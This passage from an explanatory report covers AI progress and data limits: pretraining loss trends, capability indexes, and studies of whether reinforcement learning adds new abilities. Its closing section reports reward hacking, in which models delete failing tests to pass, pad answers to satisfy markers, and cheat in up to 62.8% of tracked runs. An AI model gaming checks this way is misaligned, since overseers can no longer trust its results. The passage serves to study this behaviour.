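The timing of progress across the industry supports Kaplan's point. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and reports that progress on it sped up at roughly the time when reasoning models appeared and leading companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. Progress had been slow before that. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for a third as long. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a writer on the forum LessWrong observes that the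 overall speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose rate of progress about doubled. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. OpenAI's models were therefore improving faster than before during the years when their pretraining loss was nearly flat.

Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the acceleration. Over the same few months, companies also began to let models use much more computation on each answer, and Epoch AI cautions that the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. One of its four measures of progress showed no acceleration. That measure came from a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has mostly not targeted.

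Loss and capability also diverged in the other direction when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend, Techkoll reports. Three METR researchers suggest that models differ not only in prediction but also in how well they use a long answer. Improvement in that skill could have kept the indexes rising before 2026, while the loss was flat. The overall rate would then have changed little when more of the progress began to come from prediction. They offer this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than METR's usual reports.

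Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much of models' improvement the loss does not capture. Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its release date and its loss before reasoning training. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of that rate (between 35% and 75%) did not depend on better prediction of text.

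### How far to trust the curve

OpenAI's data comes from one company and one set of held-out code, which OpenAI acknowledges is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Recent models train more heavily on code, so a test made only of code could exaggerate their progress. Ivanov measured open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that the three losses rose and fell closely together. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, but OpenAI may have changed its data mix much more than the makers of those open models did.

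A change in how text is split into tokens can also change the average loss per token. GPT-4o used a scheme with a larger vocabulary than the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which usually means fewer, longer tokens. Suppose a file has a total loss of 250 and the old scheme splits it into 250 tokens, for an average of 1.00. If the new scheme splits it into 225 tokens, the average rises to 1.11, although the model is just as good at predicting the file. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. An uncorrected change would have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat period look flatter than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the scheme had changed again, to shorter tokens.

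OpenAI's use of AI to write its own software may also have distorted the results. If its models wrote some of the test code, later models trained on similar output would predict that code better without being any better at predicting what people write. Knowing when the test code was written would help to settle this.

These losses can't be compared between companies, because each company uses its own test data and software, and even the layout of the test text affects the result. According to oaoage, Kaplan therefore advises comparing only the slopes. A company could also raise its loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could be as capable as any other model. This would matter if companies agreed to limits on loss, as Pachocki proposes.

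The test contains no ordinary prose, which is its most serious gap for the quantity argument. Developers can have models write new code and check that it runs, but model-written history or journalism is much harder to check. Loss on code could therefore keep falling even if useful human prose had already run out. Ivanov's results on web text are somewhat reassuring, but they don't cover the leading closed models.

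### Why the loss was flat and then fell

Two facts count against the idea that a shortage of text caused the flat years. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, had a clearly lower loss than the models before it, so OpenAI could still improve prediction by training a bigger one. And by METR's reading in Techkoll, Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, although both companies had the same public web to learn from.

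Cost is a more plausible explanation. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI needed much of its hardware to serve users, and smaller models are much cheaper to run. According to a social-media summary of a November 2025 interview with the OpenAI researcher Łukasz Kaiser, reposted in *The Open Road* (2025), OpenAI turned to more efficient models with the same capability for this reason. It expected many more processors in 2026 and planned to return to very large models. Kaiser reportedly said that scaling still improved models, but placed it near the top of its S-curve, where gains level off. The summary is a weak source, but it gave this explanation before the loss began to fall, and the fall came in 2026, when the processors were expected.

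More computing power may not be enough to explain the speed-up in 2026. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, steady growth in computing power makes the loss fall more and more slowly, so a sudden speed-up requires an abrupt change. This could be a much larger training run, a better algorithm, a better choice of text, more model-written text, or several of these at once. Raschka gives working out how much code to include as an example of the dull work that can produce such gains. OpenAI says that more "fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027, which suggests that it sees room for new methods, but this is a forecast and doesn't explain the earlier speed-up.

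Outsiders can't separate these causes. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training, which would show whether OpenAI was using more of it or using it more efficiently. Outsiders could test the prediction about text only if OpenAI disclosed how many different tokens each model was trained on, how often they were repeated, and what share people had written. If the 2026 models used mostly new human text, the supply was larger than people feared. If they used mostly repeated or model-written text, developers may have worked around a real shortage.

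### The prediction, period by period

The prediction that pretraining would stall looks right for OpenAI, on its own test, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to late 2025. But the stall probably had more to do with model size than with the supply of text, and if so, the prediction deserves little credit. The prediction that AI would stop improving failed in the same period. The best score did not rise for about a year after GPT-4, but then progress roughly doubled in speed while OpenAI's loss stayed the same.

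The stall ended in 2026. Sutskever's statement is hard to score. Pretraining continues and has become more productive, but it may rely on ingredients that would count as a change from "pre-training as we know it". He was right about the broader point that developers would add other ways to train, and o1 had already shown one when he spoke.

The forecast that developers will be using the entire stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032 remains untested. If it comes true and nobody finds a substitute, Ivanov's estimate suggests that models would keep improving at roughly half the present rate. Ivanov doubts that the figure can simply be applied to the leading closed models, particularly if companies responded by putting all their effort into the remaining sources of improvement.

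## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the pretrained model lacked

If developers run short of human text, reinforcement learning is one of the main ways left to improve language models. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 suggests that reinforcement learning can raise capability without improving prediction. Many people who believe in a ceiling accept such gains but argue that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model had already learned from human text. Others accept that it adds abilities in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but doubt that those abilities carry over to other work.

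### Learning from experience

David Silver helped build AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton invented the temporal difference learning that Tesauro used in backgammon. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data sets a ceiling on AI capability, and they propose a way past it. They write that imitating people "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies go beyond what anyone has written down. They add that imitation preserves mistakes. A system trained on the thinking of a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and only contact with the real world could have corrected it.

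"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes that AI systems generate their own data by acting and observing the results. Its main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced another 100 million by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton warn that reinforcement learning also has a ceiling if people judge each action before seeing its results, because the system can't discover strategies that the judges undervalue. They would rather reward measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam scores.

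Nothing since has refuted the claim about imitation, because the models that later outperformed mathematicians and programmers did not rely on imitation alone.

Sutton goes further and doubts that language models are the right starting point. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he calls them a dead end because they lack real goals and don't keep learning from experience once they are in use. Patel, the host, replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, as they had in AlphaGo Master. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, also call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. Sutton's claim that language models are a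 dead end can't be scored yet because it has no deadline or measure.

The investor Martín Casado objected in June 2026 that models may stay "B+" players because reinforcement learning does not generalise. If he is right, developers would have to train a model separately on each kind of work they want it to excel at, and many kinds of work cannot be checked automatically.

### Counting successes over many attempts

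To test whether reinforcement learning has added an ability, researchers usually give the original model and the trained one many attempts at the same problems. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems. In practice nobody knows *p*. Researchers generate *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* would include a correct one:

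1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The original model succeeds on each 2% of the time, while the trained model succeeds on one 90% of the time and never on the other. With one attempt per problem, the original model averages 2% and the trained model 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the original model averages about 87% and the trained model 50%. The original model moves ahead at the 35th attempt. Training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but the model can no longer solve a problem it used to solve occasionally.

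### The original model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models usually overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

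In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it on 821 olympiad-style problems they had kept out of training.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in the first column and barely lowered the second. The next 300 raised the first column by about three points and lowered the second by more than four. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

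The trained models also solved few problems that the original models had not. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, all of which were among the 23 that the original model had solved. The original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. This check covered only two problems.

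Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model limits what this kind of training can achieve. They contrast it with distillation, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning. A distilled model beat its original at every number of attempts they tried. They say the result differs from AlphaGo Zero's because a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves. Random exploration would almost never find a good answer, so training has to rely on answers that pretraining already made fairly likely. They leave open whether much more training would change the result.

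### Problems the original model never solved

Several researchers have since looked for cases where a model learns to solve problems it previously could not. In an early reply, the ProRL project trained a model for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL expanded what the model could solve on tasks where the original did poorly, particularly puzzles involving letters drawn on a grid.

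Sun and colleagues' own experiment is cleaner because neither the programming language it used nor the puzzle solutions could have been in any pretraining data. They invented a small language based on a 2010 browser game, in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and made up new puzzles. On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts.

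Training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement because no attempt passed. The researchers began instead by rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed. This produced almost no complete solutions, but it improved the model enough to make a few possible. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%.

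This result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a language model beyond what it could already do in a realistic number of attempts. The model had learned general programming from human code, but not how to solve these puzzles. The result depends on tests that gave partial credit, which a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer doesn't offer.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that overall averages hide such gains. They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that training made some of them solvable. More problems that had been solvable no longer were, so the total number of solvable problems still fell. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail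 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

They blame the losses on training that continues after it has stopped being useful. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256. The practice still makes the model's answers more uniform, and rare solutions disappear. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the average single-attempt score on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

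The researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, penalising the wrong answers, and pass@256 rose above the original model's. Their final method, which gives such problems most of the weight, raised it from 53% to 63% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On two larger benchmarks, the method did little more than prevent a decline.

Reinforcement learning achieves more with a small amount of outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) located the problems just at or beyond a model's limit, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than for the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But the worked solutions came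 from a teacher, so this is partly a case of adding data.

### A trillion parameters

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest published test is *Ring-Zero*, in which Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter pretrained model without human examples of reasoning. Early in training, the share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose, so it did more than repeat what it could already do. That share then levelled off, while its success rate with one attempt kept rising.

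The starting model mattered a great deal. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while a model one-tenth the size reached only 72% after 5,200. Tang and colleagues call pretrained knowledge "a rigid upper bound" and write that reinforcement learning can't produce a proof technique missing from the pretraining data. The plateau is consistent with this claim but doesn't establish it, because they didn't remove any techniques from the data. A much better test would be an experiment like the one on tropical cyclones, in which researchers removed strong storms from a weather model's training set.

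*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It argues that training with a reward can create abilities as part of a larger system in which search, interaction or new information changes what the model tries. It distinguishes this from only adjusting the odds of answers the model already gives. Sun and colleagues' partial credit was new information that changed what the model tried.

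### Whether one success in a thousand is an ability

Yue and colleagues' conclusion also depends on treating a rare success as something the model can do. They concede that picking words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero's network could likewise have played a brilliant game by chance before any training, but nobody would say it already knew how to play Go.

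With a more realistic number of attempts, a model may still reach the right answer by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that many mathematics benchmarks have a limited range of possible answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends between 2 and 32 attempts.

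Guessing can't fully explain the crossing. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. They also read the original model's reasoning on the 25 school-level problems it solved least often, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

A rare correct answer helps only if someone can recognise it. A programmer with good tests can generate a thousand programs and keep the one that works, as AlphaCode did, but a patient who receives a thousand diagnoses can't tell which one is correct. When users can't check the answers, making a model reliable gives them something they didn't have before, even if the right answer was always among its possible outputs.

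Greater reliability on single steps can also give a model new abilities on longer tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier", meaning that the chance of completing a chain of steps is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve it 12% of the time. Measured by pass@k at any practical *k*, this would look like a new ability, although training had only improved steps the model could already perform.

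### A few different decisions

Two studies from October 2026 looked more closely at what reinforcement learning changes in a model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The training had raised its success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever it differed from the original's. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the original model's score to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the full gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2%.

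So the original model could do most of the work but lacked a small number of decisions about how to proceed. Even a few such decisions can determine whether a model solves a problem. Zhang and colleagues also tried "sharpening" the original model, using a sampling method that favours whole answers to which it already assigns high probability. On these problems, this worked no better than always choosing the most likely next token, so the trained model's decisions were not just the result of strengthening the original's existing tendencies.

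The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. This suggests that the loss of variety is a side effect of the training and is not necessary for better decisions.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models with up to 32 billion parameters and divided each one's improvement into three parts: finishing an answer before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of problems. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, by generating more answers or reading the solutions, and just 3.5% held up.

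Some of the apparent improvement came only from shorter answers. On problems where the trained models did better under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the original models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80%. A successor to ProRL improved on physics, at the token limit used in its training, entirely because it finished more answers within that limit.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes small and medium-sized open models much more reliable but adds few new solutions, so the ceiling argument has mostly held in these cases. It has failed as a claim about reinforcement learning in general, because of results like Sun and colleagues'. It is untested for the leading commercial models, whose developers train them for far longer on more varied tasks and don't publish comparisons with the original models over many attempts.

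### From mathematics to other work

Yang's study is also some of the best evidence on generalisation. The 20 models had trained on contest mathematics, and for nearly all of those with published details, physics made up at most about 1% of the problems. Sixteen started from models that already finished almost all their physics answers in time, and all 16 became more accurate on physics, by about 3 points on average. On contest mathematics, a similar measure rose by about 8 points for models whose starting versions usually finished in time. So the training also improved performance in physics, a neighbouring subject that uses much of the same algebra, but by less than half as much.

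In mathematics and programming, how well a model generalises depends on what the new problem requires. Models can often solve larger or recombined versions of the tasks they trained on. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to build expressions with unseen structures. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

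Practising the component skills separately is less effective than practising them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared the two approaches on tasks about data structures and found that models needed practice on the combined tasks to learn how the skills interact. Abreu and colleagues found much the same for models trained by imitation, which had to see facts being combined.

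Problems that call for a new strategy are harder still. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But on similar-looking problems that needed a different approach, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. In one case where the original model had done unusually well, training lowered its accuracy. Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. The trained models could handle harder and combined versions of the task, but struggled when a special starting position called for a different kind of solution.

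These results partly support Casado. Reinforcement learning generalises, but the benefit shrinks as the new task becomes less like the training tasks. "B+" is clearly too low for contest programming, where AI has beaten the best people, but Casado's point is about work less like the training tasks. The evidence there is limited, because even the physics problems had answers that a program could mark. A direct test would be to train one of two copies of a pretrained model on mathematics and code, then have experts compare the two models' legal advice or project plans without knowing which was which.

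### When the check is wrong

Even when a program can mark the answers, training improves a model only as far as those marks are reliable. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task. One solves it properly, and another deletes the test that was failing. Both earn full marks, so training strengthens both equally. On tasks the model can't solve, only deleting the test earns marks, so over many tasks training may strengthen that trick more than it strengthens proper solutions. Once the trick works on every task, the score can't rise further, and training no longer rewards the model for learning to solve the hard ones.

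Milder versions are common. Tang and colleagues compared two rules for formatting answers, using a smaller model than their main one. Under the looser rule, the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. The stricter rule prevented this by giving credit only to responses that ended properly. Chen and colleagues found that the original models' scores rose on every benchmark when a correct answer counted anywhere in the response. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches models, among other things, to put the answer where the marking program checks for it.

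Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained models on 40 kinds of puzzle. In geometry, the models' written steps became easier to verify and influenced the answer more. In puzzles about rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague or incomplete plan. That reasoning would be less help than before to someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

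Silver and Sutton's measured rewards have the same problem. Their list of possible signals includes likes, profits and exam results, and a system can raise all of these without doing what its user wants. They suggest letting users report their satisfaction and adjusting the reward accordingly, but the reward then depends on human judgment again, and users can't report problems they fail to notice.

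Current models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that found cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. The tracker tests finished products, so it can't show how much of the cheating came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, had the lowest rate, which suggests that a model can be highly capable without cheating often.
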